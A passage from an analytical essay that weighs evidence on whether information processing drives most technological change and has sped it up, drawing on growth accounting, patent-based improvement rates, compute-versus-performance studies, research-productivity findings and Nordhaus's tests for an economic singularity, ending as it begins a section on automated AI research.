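Brains changed too little to explain most of the technological change since farming began, but as Yudkowsky argues, they may still have limited its speed. Kremer's formula is consistent with both claims. It treats research productivity per person, g, as constant, so g cannot explain why growth sped up. But doubling g would double the growth rate, so a population that took 12,000 years to grow from one size to another would have needed only 6,000.

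A better brain could raise research productivity (g), but Kremer notes that g also varies with political and economic institutions and may rise with income.

The benefit of a better brain would probably also depend on how much people already knew. Franklin's men were capable and had two years to learn how to live in the Arctic, but they lacked local knowledge and died. The Inuit knowledge that later kept Amundsen alive would have been useless to an animal that could not learn it. Intelligence and knowledge seem to complement each other in these cases, so better minds might achieve far more with today's knowledge than they could have in the Stone Age.

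## How much of present technological change comes from information processing

Estimates from American data differ widely on claim 2, that digital information processing drives most technological change now. In one set of estimates, software accounts for about a seventh of the growth in output per hour. In a rough calculation from patents, information technology as a whole accounts for more than four fifths of the improvement in the largest fields of invention.

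### Accounts that divide the economy into hardware and software

Growiec and colleagues applied growth accounting to the United States from 1968 to 2019, using the four inputs of their model instead of the usual capital and labour. GDP grew by 2.71 percent a year, which they divide up in two versions:

| Source of growth | Main version (points a year) | Share | With changing job tasks (points a year) | Share |
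|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive work | 1.13 | 42% | 1.14 | 42% |
| Digital software | 0.75 | 28% | 1.28 | 47% |
| Physical capital | 0.64 | 24% | 0.34 | 12% |
| Physical labour | 0.17 | 6% | −0.11 | −4% |
| Unexplained | 0.02 | 1% | 0.06 | 2% |

The main version assumes that each occupation kept the same mixture of manual and cognitive work for fifty years, so the share of cognitive work rises only when people move into different occupations. The other version lets the work within each occupation change, as it did in West German records that begin in the 1970s.

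Human and digital cognition together account for about 70 percent of growth in the main version and 90 percent in the other, so most growth came from information processing if that includes human thought. Digital software alone accounts for less than half of growth in both versions.

Digital software's contribution was strongest in the 1970s and from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, and has been weaker since. The authors speculate that the weaker period is a lull before a wave of AI automation. The strong contribution in the 1970s is odd because few offices had a computer then, so it is worth checking what the authors count as digital software.

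### What counts as digital software

To separate software from hardware in American investment, Growiec and colleagues count buildings entirely as hardware and intellectual property entirely as software. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) defines intellectual property as software, research and development, and artistic originals such as films, books and music. Their method therefore counts a drug company's laboratory work and a Hollywood film as digital software. In the official figures for 2019 to 2024, intellectual property added 1.6 percentage points a year to the growth of capital, of which software contributed only about 0.9.

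Equipment is harder to divide, since no statistics show how much of a machine's value lies in its code. The paper instead uses a proxy from O*NET, an American database of occupations. It counts a larger part of a type of equipment as software if people use that equipment in more mental jobs. Because equipment includes furniture, a lawyer's desk could count as containing more software than a welding robot. The paper calls the assumption tentative and notes a lack of data to check it.

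Under these choices, digital software makes up 48 percent of American capital in 2019, only five points more than in 1968. That implies 43 percent of the country's capital was already digital software in 1968, which is not true in any ordinary sense. The fitted model also gives digital software about 16 percent of national income, while Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2 percent of the economy.

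Dividing equipment using only the 200 or 300 most manual and most mental jobs gave a smaller stock of digital software that grew at nearly the same rate. Growth accounting depends on growth rates, so the results hardly changed. But this check tests only the division of equipment, not the classification of films and drug research.

The model assigns all technological progress to the software factor, and this matters even more for claim 2. In the main version, the authors set this progress at 1.5 percent a year. With it included, digital software grows by 4.8 percent a year and human cognitive work by 2.8 percent. The assumed progress accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.75 points of economic growth from digital software, and 0.6 of the 1.13 points from human cognitive work. So nearly a third of all economic growth counts as information processing by definition.

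The tiny unexplained remainder does not confirm the model either, because the authors fitted the model to average growth. When the model includes changing job tasks, the assumed rate of progress drops from 1.5 to 0.7 percent a year, because those changes account for much of what the authors had called progress. This version also applies West German data from four points in time to fifty years of American history, and the authors regard the resulting change in jobs as an upper bound. Even with that upper bound, digital software does not account for most growth.

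### Information technology's share of productivity growth

Conventional growth accounts use narrower categories. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, define information technology (IT) as computer hardware, software and communication equipment, and treat semiconductors as an industry that supplies the other three. Output per hour can rise because workers in any industry have more IT to work with, or because the industries that make IT become more efficient. The figures below are for American business outside farming.

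| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour (% a year) | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| From using more IT (points) | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| From making IT more efficiently (points) | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Total from IT (points) | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| IT's share of growth | 49% | 49% | 41% |
| Software's share of growth | 14% | 12% | 15% |

IT's share never reaches half, though it comes close in the first two periods. That is still a large share for a small part of the economy. Software's share is much lower because most of the gains came from chips, computers and communication equipment. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites a looser estimate that IT has contributed more than a third of all productivity improvement since 1974.

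Output per hour also rises when workers get more machines, so total factor productivity tracks technological change more closely. After allowing for the business cycle and the disruption of installing new equipment, Byrne and colleagues find that total factor productivity grew by 0.50 percent a year in the first period, 1.61 percent in the second and 0.34 percent in the third. The industries that make IT supplied 72 percent of this growth in the first period, 45 percent in the second and 82 percent in the third. On this measure, most technological change came from IT in two of the three periods. IT's share was highest in 2004–12, when total growth was lowest, because productivity growth in the rest of business had almost disappeared.

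The middle period is the hardest to interpret. Total factor productivity outside the IT-making industries added 0.90 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, compared with 0.13 before and 0.06 afterwards. None of this counts towards IT's share in the table. If computers allowed shops and warehouses to reorganise their work, some of it should count. Including all of it would raise IT's share of that growth from 49 to 78 percent.

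Some evidence supports crediting information processing with part of present technological change. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) traces the slowdown to industries that make IT or use it intensively. Manufacturing, wholesale trade and retail trade account for more than 80 percent of the slowdown but only 28 percent of working hours. However, the economists Gordon and Sayed point out that Western Europe had access to the same technology and did not get the same benefit. Computers may have been necessary for the earlier American productivity gains, but they were evidently not sufficient.

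Estimates for the same years can also change a good deal. The San Francisco Fed (2001) reports that two of the same economists, Oliner and Sichel, attributed 0.82 points of a 1.04-point rise in productivity growth during the 1990s to IT, or 79 percent. In their later work with Byrne, which compares longer periods, IT accounts for 0.73 points of a 1.50-point rise, or 49 percent.

Part of the uncertainty comes from measuring prices. If a new chip costs the same as last year's and does twice as much, statisticians should record that the price of computing has halved. When they miss some of the improvement, they understate the chip industry's progress. Byrne and colleagues argue that the official index may have substantially understated the fall in semiconductor prices after the mid-2000s, and they use an alternative index in which prices fall faster.

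A later estimate by David Byrne and Carol Corrado, reported by the think tank ITIF (2016), puts IT's contribution at 1.4 points a year from 2004 to 2014, more than twice the 0.64 points that Byrne and his earlier co-authors found for 2004 to 2012. But official productivity growth averaged about half a percent a year between 2010 and 2015. The periods differ, but if the later estimate is right, either the rest of the economy was becoming less productive or the official figure was too low. Because the estimate exceeds the total growth it is supposed to explain, it is weak support for the claim that most technological change comes from information processing.

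### The latest productivity figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour grew by 2.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. Total factor productivity growth rose from 0.6 to 1.0 percent. These figures allow a rough estimate of the part of IT's contribution that comes from using it, though they do not measure IT's contribution directly.

From 2019 to 2024, capital grew by 2.6 percent a year. Software contributed about 0.9 points of this and information-processing equipment 0.4, together about half. The official figures imply that capital has a weight of about three eighths in production, so these 1.3 points would have added about 0.5 points a year to output. That is a little over a fifth of the growth in output per hour, similar to the share in the three earlier periods, when using more IT accounted for between 23 and 26 percent. The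 true figure may be lower, since information-processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments.

This leaves out efficiency gains in making IT. If those gains are still nearly as large as the gains from using IT, IT again accounts for roughly two fifths of growth in output per hour.

Recent investment figures look more dramatic. Software investment grew by 11.1 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, faster than any other type, according to an official finding reported by Indeed Hiring Lab, the jobs website's research arm. FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real private fixed investment* (2025) shows that information-processing equipment and software added 7.55 percentage points to the annualised growth of private investment in the first quarter of 2025. These figures measure spending rather than its results. Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.5 percent in 2024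 to 0.8 percent in 2025, though a single year is weak evidence either way.

### Estimating the pace of 1,757 technologies

Patents can show which technologies improve fastest, as well as how many inventions people make in each. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used them to estimate how fast performance improves in nearly every field of American patenting. Direct measurements over long periods exist for only a few dozen technologies, so they worked out the rest from the links between patents:

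1. They sorted about 5.1 million patents granted between 1976 and 2015. Each patent has classes in both an American and an international system. Patents that share a class in each system form a field, such as combustion engines. Fields with at least 100 patents number 1,757 and contain 97 percent of the total.
2. They scored each patent's centrality, meaning how often it lies on a chain of citations that connects other patents. They compared the score with those in 1,000 reshuffled versions of the citation network, because a patent's age and subject also affect how often others cite it. The result runs from 0 to 1.
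3. They took 30 technologies with measured improvement rates and fitted a formula linking each rate to the average centrality of the technology's patents.
4. They applied the formula to all 1,757 fields.

Leaving out a correction for the use of logarithms, the formula is:

yearly improvement = e^(6.217 × average centrality − 4.974)

A centrality of 0.5 gives an improvement rate of about 15 percent a year, 0.6 gives 29 percent, 0.8 gives 100 percent and 0.9 gives 186 percent. An error of 0.1 in centrality therefore changes the estimated rate most for the fastest technologies. In earlier work, Triulzi and colleagues found a strong correlation of 0.8 between this kind of centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

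Estimated improvement rates run from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent for managing computer networks. Of all the technologies, 82.7 percent improve by less than 25 percent a year, and more than 60 percent improve by less than 12.5 percent. Candles and hand tools improve by 2.8 percent.

| Field | Estimated improvement a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
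| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 2 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5.5 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 10 years |

The 20 fastest-improving fields all involve software. Singh and colleagues associate Moore's Law with an improvement rate of 36.5 percent a year. Only 201 fields improve faster than that, and more than half of them are in computing and communications, a category that contains only a tenth of all fields.

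The extreme rates for software are extrapolations. Singh and colleagues say that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods, so the rates come from a formula fitted to other technologies. At 228.8 percent a year, network management would become about 150,000 times better in a decade, and it is hard to say what about it would become that much larger, faster or cheaper. The ranking of software above batteries and drugs is much more believable than the exact rates.

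A product can also improve slowly even when one of its components improves quickly. The formula gives an improvement rate of 175.9 percent a year for software that measures and calculates values for engine control, but only 14 percent for combustion engines, which still have to burn fuel in metal cylinders however good the software is.

### Software's share of invention

Patent counts help show how much of all technological change comes from software. Improvement rates alone cannot show this, because a field that improves very fast might be very small. Singh and colleagues publish patent counts for the 50 largest fields. Eight of these are in computing, from databases and networks to online commerce and image analysis, and they contain about 304,000 patents, or 6 percent of all the patents in the study. Adding telecommunications, digital video, chips and circuits, data storage, displays and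 fibre optics brings the total to about 21 percent. Both figures are minimums, because the smaller fields contain more such patents. They also pool four decades, so they may understate the share today.

Multiplying each field's patent count by its improvement rate gives a crude measure of where improvement takes place. The last column below repeats the calculation with every field's rate capped at the semiconductor rate, in case the software rates are exaggerated.

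| Group, within the 50 largest fields | Share of patents | Share of improvement | Share with rates capped at 42.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, mainly software | 15% | 44% | 23% |
| Other information technology | 38% | 42% | 53% |
| Everything else | 47% | 14% | 24% |

On this measure, information technology as a whole clearly accounts for most improvement, even with the cap, but software alone does not. However, the 50 fields hold only 39 percent of all patents, and the result might differ for the many small mechanical fields outside them. Like any simple patent count, the calculation also gives every patent equal weight.

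Counting patents in computing classes misses much of the software that other industries use. The engine-control field, for example, combines a class for measuring and testing with one for controlling engines, neither of which is a computing class. A carmaker's new braking program might appear under vehicles, and a hospital scanner's image software under medical diagnosis. Software's share of invention is therefore larger than computing's share of patents, but a count by class cannot show how much larger.

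Research spending has a similar problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used to count firms' research on their own software as software but now counts it as research and development, so a carmaker's work on driver-assistance programs is in the same category as its work on gearboxes. The official software category can't be used instead, because it includes ordinary purchases such as payroll programs. Software added about 0.9 percentage points a year to the growth of capital in 2019–24, compared with 0.7 for research and development, but that does not mean more than half of research was about software.

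Even an exact figure for research spending would not settle claim 2, because more effort does not reliably bring faster improvement. Singh and colleagues use the number of patents in a field as a rough measure of research effort, and find that it explains only about 2 percent of the variation in improvement rates. They think a field gains more from advances elsewhere than from its own research effort. If so, software's share of research spending could be much lower or higher than its share of progress.

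### Improvement in computers and improvement because of computers

Productivity and patent data mostly record where an improvement happens, not what made it possible. If chemists and optical engineers find a way to print smaller circuits, the gain counts towards information technology, which overstates IT's share for the purposes of claim 2. If a laboratory finds a drug by simulation, the gain counts towards pharmaceuticals, which understates IT's share.

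Growth accounting also doesn't measure how much output would have been lost without computers, because it credits each kind of capital with what that capital earns. If computers had never existed, firms would have spent at least some of the money on other equipment, which by itself would make the loss smaller than IT's measured contribution. But the economy would also have lost every improvement in other industries that depended on computers. Thompson and colleagues attribute between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in five computing applications, including weather forecasting and oil exploration, to greater computing power, but nobody has a comparable figure for the whole economy.

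It is reasonable to say that information technology accounts for most of the improvement in the largest patent fields, and for most of total factor productivity growth in 1974–95 and 2004–12. For growth in output per hour, "most" is a slight exaggeration, because the best-documented estimates of information technology's share are between 41 and 49 percent. Software alone accounts for less than half by all of these measures.

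## Whether more information processing has made progress faster

The evidence that computers account for much of today's technological change does not establish claim 3, that they have raised its overall rate. In a few fields, researchers have compared records of computing power and performance and found that the two rise closely together. The link is much harder to see in drug discovery, chip research and national productivity.

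### What ten times the computing power buys

Thompson and colleagues collected such records for chess programs, Go programs, American weather forecasts, predictions of protein structure and offshore exploratory drilling by the oil company BP. For each field, they estimated how much performance rises with a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Gain with ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points | Growth of computing power (% a year) |
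|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 | 38 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 | 95 |
| Temperature three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 | 48 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 | 145 |
| BP's drilling | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 | 70 |

Elo points rate players, and a player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80 percent. The protein score measures how closely a predicted structure matches the real one. "Variation explained" would be 100 percent if performance followed computing power perfectly. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, it is between 73 and 92 percent.

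These gains are small for such large increases in computing power. If each player in a chess game has ten options per turn, a program that looks four turns ahead has to check 10,000 positions, while one that looks six turns ahead has to check a million, or a hundred times as many. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

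Thompson and colleagues conclude that exponential growth in computing power brings only linear gains in performance. The American weather agency's computing power grew by 48.2 percent a year, or tenfold in just under six years. With each tenfold increase, the forecast improved by about a third of a degree. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error three days ahead fell from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. At the same growth rate, computing power would have increased about 50 million-fold over those 45 years. By the estimate in the table, that increase accounts for about 2.5 degrees of the 2.8-degree improvement.

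The unit of measurement also affects how impressive a gain looks. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so chess programs' average gain of 37.6 points a year raised their odds against a fixed opponent by about 24 percent a year. The paper also fits curves in which a given percentage increase in computing power brings a fixed percentage improvement in performance. Those curves fit about as well overall, and they show the three-day forecast error shrinking by about 1.4 percent a year. In all these versions, steady growth in computing power gives steady improvement, and performance would accelerate only if computing power grew by a larger percentage each year.

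Falling computing prices made this affordable. If prices stopped falling, each further third of a degree would need a computer costing ten times as much as the last. Thompson and colleagues therefore expect progress in many fields to slow as chip improvements slow.

### How much of the credit belongs to computing power

Computing power and performance both rose over time in all five fields, and any two rising series will look related, so Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis on the changes from one data point to the next. The share of variation explained by computing power fell from 88 to 3 percent in chess, from 49 to 24 percent in Go, from 85 to 18 percent in drilling and from 94 to 37 percent in three-day forecasts. For longer forecasts, the relationship lost statistical significance. They point out that the test is demanding, because programmers may need years to make full use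 of a new computer.

They put more trust in experiments. To find out whether a computer twice as powerful would improve its forecasts, the weather agency can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours. The results help it decide whether to ask for funding. Such experiments are good evidence that more computing power improves forecasts, but they can't be used to work out how much of the past improvement came from computing power, because the algorithms were improving too.

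The estimates for computing power include the effect of any improvement in algorithms that came at the same time. In chess, that effect could be a large part of the total. The paper cites a calculation that a modern chess program running on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue beat him with vastly more computing power. Better programs must have contributed far more than the 12 percent of variation that computing power leaves unexplained.

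The protein estimate has the same problem and far less data. Of around 200 papers on protein prediction, only five gave enough information to work out the computing power used, and two of those describe versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system. A second analysis in the paper keeps the method fixed and varies only the computing power. The printed coefficients equal a gain of 0.3 to 0.8 points for ten times the computing power, although the text describes them as 3 to 8 percent. If the coefficients are right, most of the 6.7 points came from better methods.

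In oil exploration, Thompson and colleagues meant to compare four companies, but only BP's data was usable. ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points, and Chevron's recorded success rate often jumped between 0 and 100 percent from one year to the next. For BP, they estimate that ten times the computing power raised the success rate by 43 percentage points, while running out of easy sites lowered it by 14 points a year. Taken literally, these estimates imply that the roughly 200,000-fold growth in BP's computing power between 1999 and 2020 added 228 points, while the loss of easy sites took away 294. A success rate can't move by more than 100 points, so the analysis probably hasn't separated the two trends properly.

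Computing power helps geologists find oil. About 70 percent of wells succeed when they use three-dimensional seismic surveys, which need a lot of computation, compared with 30 to 35 percent without them. But BP needed some of its extra computing power to make up for the loss of easy sites. Research in general may face the same problem if the easiest discoveries come first.

### More research for the same progress

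Medicine is the best-known example of research getting less productive while its tools improve. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold over sixty years. Drug companies acquired computers, gene sequencing and automated laboratories during the same period. These tools did not stop the decline, though it might have been steeper without them. Scannell's team suggested several causes, including stricter regulation and the difficulty of improving on existing drugs that were already good.

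AI might reverse the decline if it produced drugs that failed less often in clinical trials. In 2025, Insilico Medicine reported a trial of rentosertib, a drug it had designed with the help of AI to treat a lung-scarring disease. After 12 weeks, patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and its main purpose was to test safety. The result is encouraging for one drug, but it doesn't show that AI has raised the number of drugs per research dollar.

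Chips are a harder case for the sceptics, because progress there has been extremely fast. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined how much research this progress took. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

The density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. This implies that research productivity has fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the rate of decline as about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its number of researchers roughly every ten years to keep Moore's Law going.

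This counts against Kurzweil's account of computing, in which the growth rate doubles whenever spending doubles. If research spending has risen roughly in proportion to the number of researchers, his formula implies that chip density should now grow 18 times as fast as in the early 1970s, but its growth rate has barely changed. Chip designers benefit more directly from better computers than almost any other researchers, yet the industry still had to hire many more of them.

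Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this a decline. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds more than 30 million times as much density as the first one did. We should expect that to take more people. Measured by added density, each researcher achieves well over a million times as much as before. Both calculations are correct, but only Bloom's measures the research effort needed to maintain the percentage growth rate.

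The same pattern appears across the economy. Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016) notes that American growth has been fairly constant for a century or more, while the number of researchers has increased greatly. Bloom and colleagues attribute the steady growth to rising research effort offsetting falling research productivity. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up in which Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

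Computers may have sped up research despite these findings. Suppose that discoveries get 5 percent harder to make every year, and better computers make researchers 3 percent more productive each year. Research productivity still falls by about 2 percent a year. Progress is faster than it would have been without better computers, but it accelerates only if the number of researchers keeps growing by more than 2 percent a year.

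### Productivity growth since 1890

If information processing has raised the overall rate of technological change, productivity growth should be higher now than before computers. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. It also reports that American total factor productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s, before most firms had a computer, and has been much lower since 1970. Growth averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014.

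By contrast, Kurzweil argues, in the Foundation for American Innovation's summary, that technical improvement is the main source of productivity growth, so accelerating improvement should make incomes grow at an accelerating rate. But output per hour grew more slowly in most of the years after Kurzweil published his book in 2005 than in the decade before. The figures below are for American business outside farming.

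| Period | Growth of output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1974–95 | 1.6 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1 |
| 2004–12 | 1.6 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to September 2026 | 2.2 |

The rise after 1995 is the best evidence that computers made the whole economy progress faster, since about half of it came from making and using information technology. But the rise lasted about nine years. Firms may have gained a good deal by reorganising their work around computers and the internet, and then had less left to gain.

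Growth has picked up again since 2019. At 2.2 percent a year, output per hour doubles in 32 years, compared with 47 years at 1.5 percent. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the latest preliminary official figures, in which output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent between July and September 2026, but by only 2.1 percent over the year to September. Figures for single quarters are unreliable, and the same release raised the estimate for the previous quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

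The choice of starting date also matters. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculates that productivity grew 2.7 percent a year from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. Growth had just started to pick up at the beginning of that period, so the calculation leaves out the weaker years before. Growth has not risen steadily since then either. It was 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, according to official figures listed by the exchange operator CME Group.

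Even the 2.2 percent for the whole period since 2019 is partly due to a revision. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, but did not change its estimates of output through the third quarter of 2025. Mainly for that reason, estimated growth since 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. This 0.2-point increase is more than a quarter of the gap between growth since 2019 and growth in 2007–19.

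Growth in output per hour has risen but is still well below its 1995–2004 rate. The rise could reflect an early boost from AI or an ordinary period of faster growth.

### Three explanations for the missing acceleration

The first explanation is that progress has accelerated but statisticians have missed it. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing a great deal that nobody had a good way to measure. Nordhaus agrees that official figures understate growth in several industries, citing mobile phones as a clear example. But this explanation works only if the amount of growth statisticians miss has increased. If they had missed half a percentage point every year since 1950, true growth would have been higher throughout but would still have slowed down.

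Many of the product improvements that statisticians miss should still appear as higher productivity in the industries that use those products. Suppose a bank buys a computer twice as good as its old one, but statisticians record it as only slightly better. The bank then seems to produce more with nearly the same equipment, and the uncounted improvement appears as growth in its total factor productivity. Nordhaus looked for a broad rise in productivity growth of this kind outside information technology and found none up to 2014. The test would not detect improvements in products that people use directly, such as a free map on a phone.

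The second explanation is that the gains are delayed, because firms adopting a new technology spend time and money on training staff and reorganising work before they produce more. Measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises, following a J-shaped curve. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a Stanford expert's argument that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is moving from the costly phase into a "harvest phase". In the official figures, growth was lower in 2025 than in 2024, so it did not double from the year before.

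Fortune (2026) also quotes Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, who found that output in the information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. He concluded that AI was contributing substantially to productivity growth. But output per worker in these industries was rising quickly long before current AI systems existed, so the figures do not measure how much of the latest rise is due to AI.

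A delay is plausible, because a similar one seems to have happened with computers, which many firms bought long before the boom of 1995. But the theory is hard to test without a date by which the gains should appear, since any disappointing year can be counted as part of the costly phase. The faster growth that follows could also end, as the computer boom did. Output per hour would then be permanently higher, but its growth rate would fall back.

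The third explanation is that AI still affects too little of the economy's work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that people used generative AI in 4.1 percent of all working hours in late 2024 and 5.7 percent by mid-2025. Only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day.

As a rough calculation, if AI made people 25 percent more productive in 5.7 percent of their hours, total output would be about 1.4 percent higher. Nearly all this use began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the gain would add about half a percentage point a year to growth. That is most of the 0.7-point difference between growth since 2019 and growth in 2007–19, though the calculation covers only part of the period since 2019. The 25 percent figure is also an assumption, and the gain would disappear if workers used the time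 they saved to take longer breaks.

Limited use is a better explanation of why AI hasn't noticeably sped up progress than of why computers in general haven't, since most offices have had computers for decades. For computers, the slow growth after 2004 seems more consistent with ideas getting harder to find, and with fast-improving products making up a smaller share of the economy as they get cheaper.

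### How Nordhaus's growth singularity would work

Nordhaus looked at past growth and asked what else should change if the economy were approaching a "singularity", which he defines for practical purposes as growth above 20 percent a year.

In his model, firms produce with labour and information capital, such as computers and software. The number of workers stays constant, while information capital gets 10 percent more productive every year. Output then grows according to this formula, where s is the share of income that goes to capital:

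growth of output = s × (improvement of capital + growth of capital) + (1 − s) × growth of labour

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, growth in output per person falls towards zero. If it is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 percent. Output then depends only on the amount of capital and how productive it is, and firms can use the output to build more capital.

Suppose the economy has reached that point, people invest a fifth of output, and each dollar's worth of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. Ignoring wear and tear, capital grows by 10 percent a year and also becomes 10 percent more productive, so output grows by about 20 percent. Roughly seven years later, capital is twice as productive. Investing the same fifth of output now makes capital grow by 20 percent a year, and output grows by 30 percent. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, growth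 exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model although the rate of innovation never changes. In growth accounting, improving capital would add s × 10 percent a year to total factor productivity, where s is capital's share of income. This contribution rises from 3 percent when capital's share is 30 percent to at most 10 percent. The rate of technological change would therefore rise and then level off, but output would keep accelerating because firms would build machines at an ever faster rate. The model supports claim 3, but it would not support claim 4 if technological change were measured by total factor productivity.

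### Nordhaus's tests and their latest results

Nordhaus first tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products that improve quickly. He compared 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 and found that those whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending over time. This slowed the growth of consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six categories related to information technology, taken as a group, instead gained share as their prices fell. But even a strong shift in spending could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving industry.

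He then listed six signs that production was heading for a singularity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates three of them every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*. The last column of the table below gives the lab's assessment of 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to track |
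| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Negative, slowly falling since 1960 | Dropped because the ratio could go either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive, but slow | Mild evidence for equipment, strong for software and research |
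| Uncounted gains appear outside information technology | Negative up to 2014 | Dropped as too hard to track |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. At its pace since 2000, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would take more than a century.

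More recent data hardly change the first date. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Nordhaus counts the rest as capital's share, which is therefore 47 percent. At his rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent in about 70 years.

A rising capital share is also weak evidence on its own. Nordhaus warns that part of the increase may come from housing or measurement errors. The Stanford lab estimates each indicator's trend up to 2019 and simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. It calls the evidence "strong" if the actual figure is higher than at least 95 percent of the simulations. An indicator can meet that standard without any recent change, by continuing to rise at its old pace. The lab chose this rule because it considers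 a lasting trend to be evidence. Its note on the capital share describes a continuing historical trend.

The lab uses five indicators to track Nordhaus's three signs and has added seven others, including interest rates and electricity generation. Of the twelve, six are neutral, four show mild evidence of a transformation and two show strong evidence. The neutral indicators include growth in output, total factor productivity and output per hour. The lab concludes that there is no decisive evidence of a transformation.

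One of the new indicators tests the feedback loop more directly than anything on Nordhaus's list. It measures the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. If machines could build more machines without human help, the share would be 100 percent, but it has been flat or has fallen slightly.

The version Nordhaus published in 2021 uses a somewhat different list of tests. According to the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, it also tests whether capital goods are getting much cheaper and whether wages are growing faster. Both results are negative. Some participants think his tests rely on fairly little short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology would change.

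The weakest part of Nordhaus's case is extending past trends in a straight line, which assumes that the elasticity of substitution stays about where it was. Once programs can do every step of a job, they could switch from complementing people to substituting for them, and the capital share might then rise much faster than half a point a year. The tests are good evidence that no growth singularity was under way by 2014, and the Stanford indicators extend much the same finding to mid-2026, but both are much weaker evidence about whether one will begin in 2035.

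This is why some economists can be alarmed by AI without disputing the figures. *We Must Act Now*, a statement that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced in July 2026, warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed it. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of its organisers, directs the lab, whose indicators had shown no decisive evidence of such a change two weeks earlier.

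## What automated research would change

People did nearly all the research behind the past century's productivity figures. Claim 4 is about what would happen if AI systems did the research instead, and it holds that software which improves software would keep raising the rate of progress. Good and Yudkowsky argued for this acceleration in general terms. Economists have since expressed the argument as a condition on a single number, r, and several groups have tried to measure r.

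### The condition for acceleration

Models of software progress usually start from an equation like this:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI software does per unit of compute. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort multiplies growth by only 1.4, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvement gets as the software gets better.

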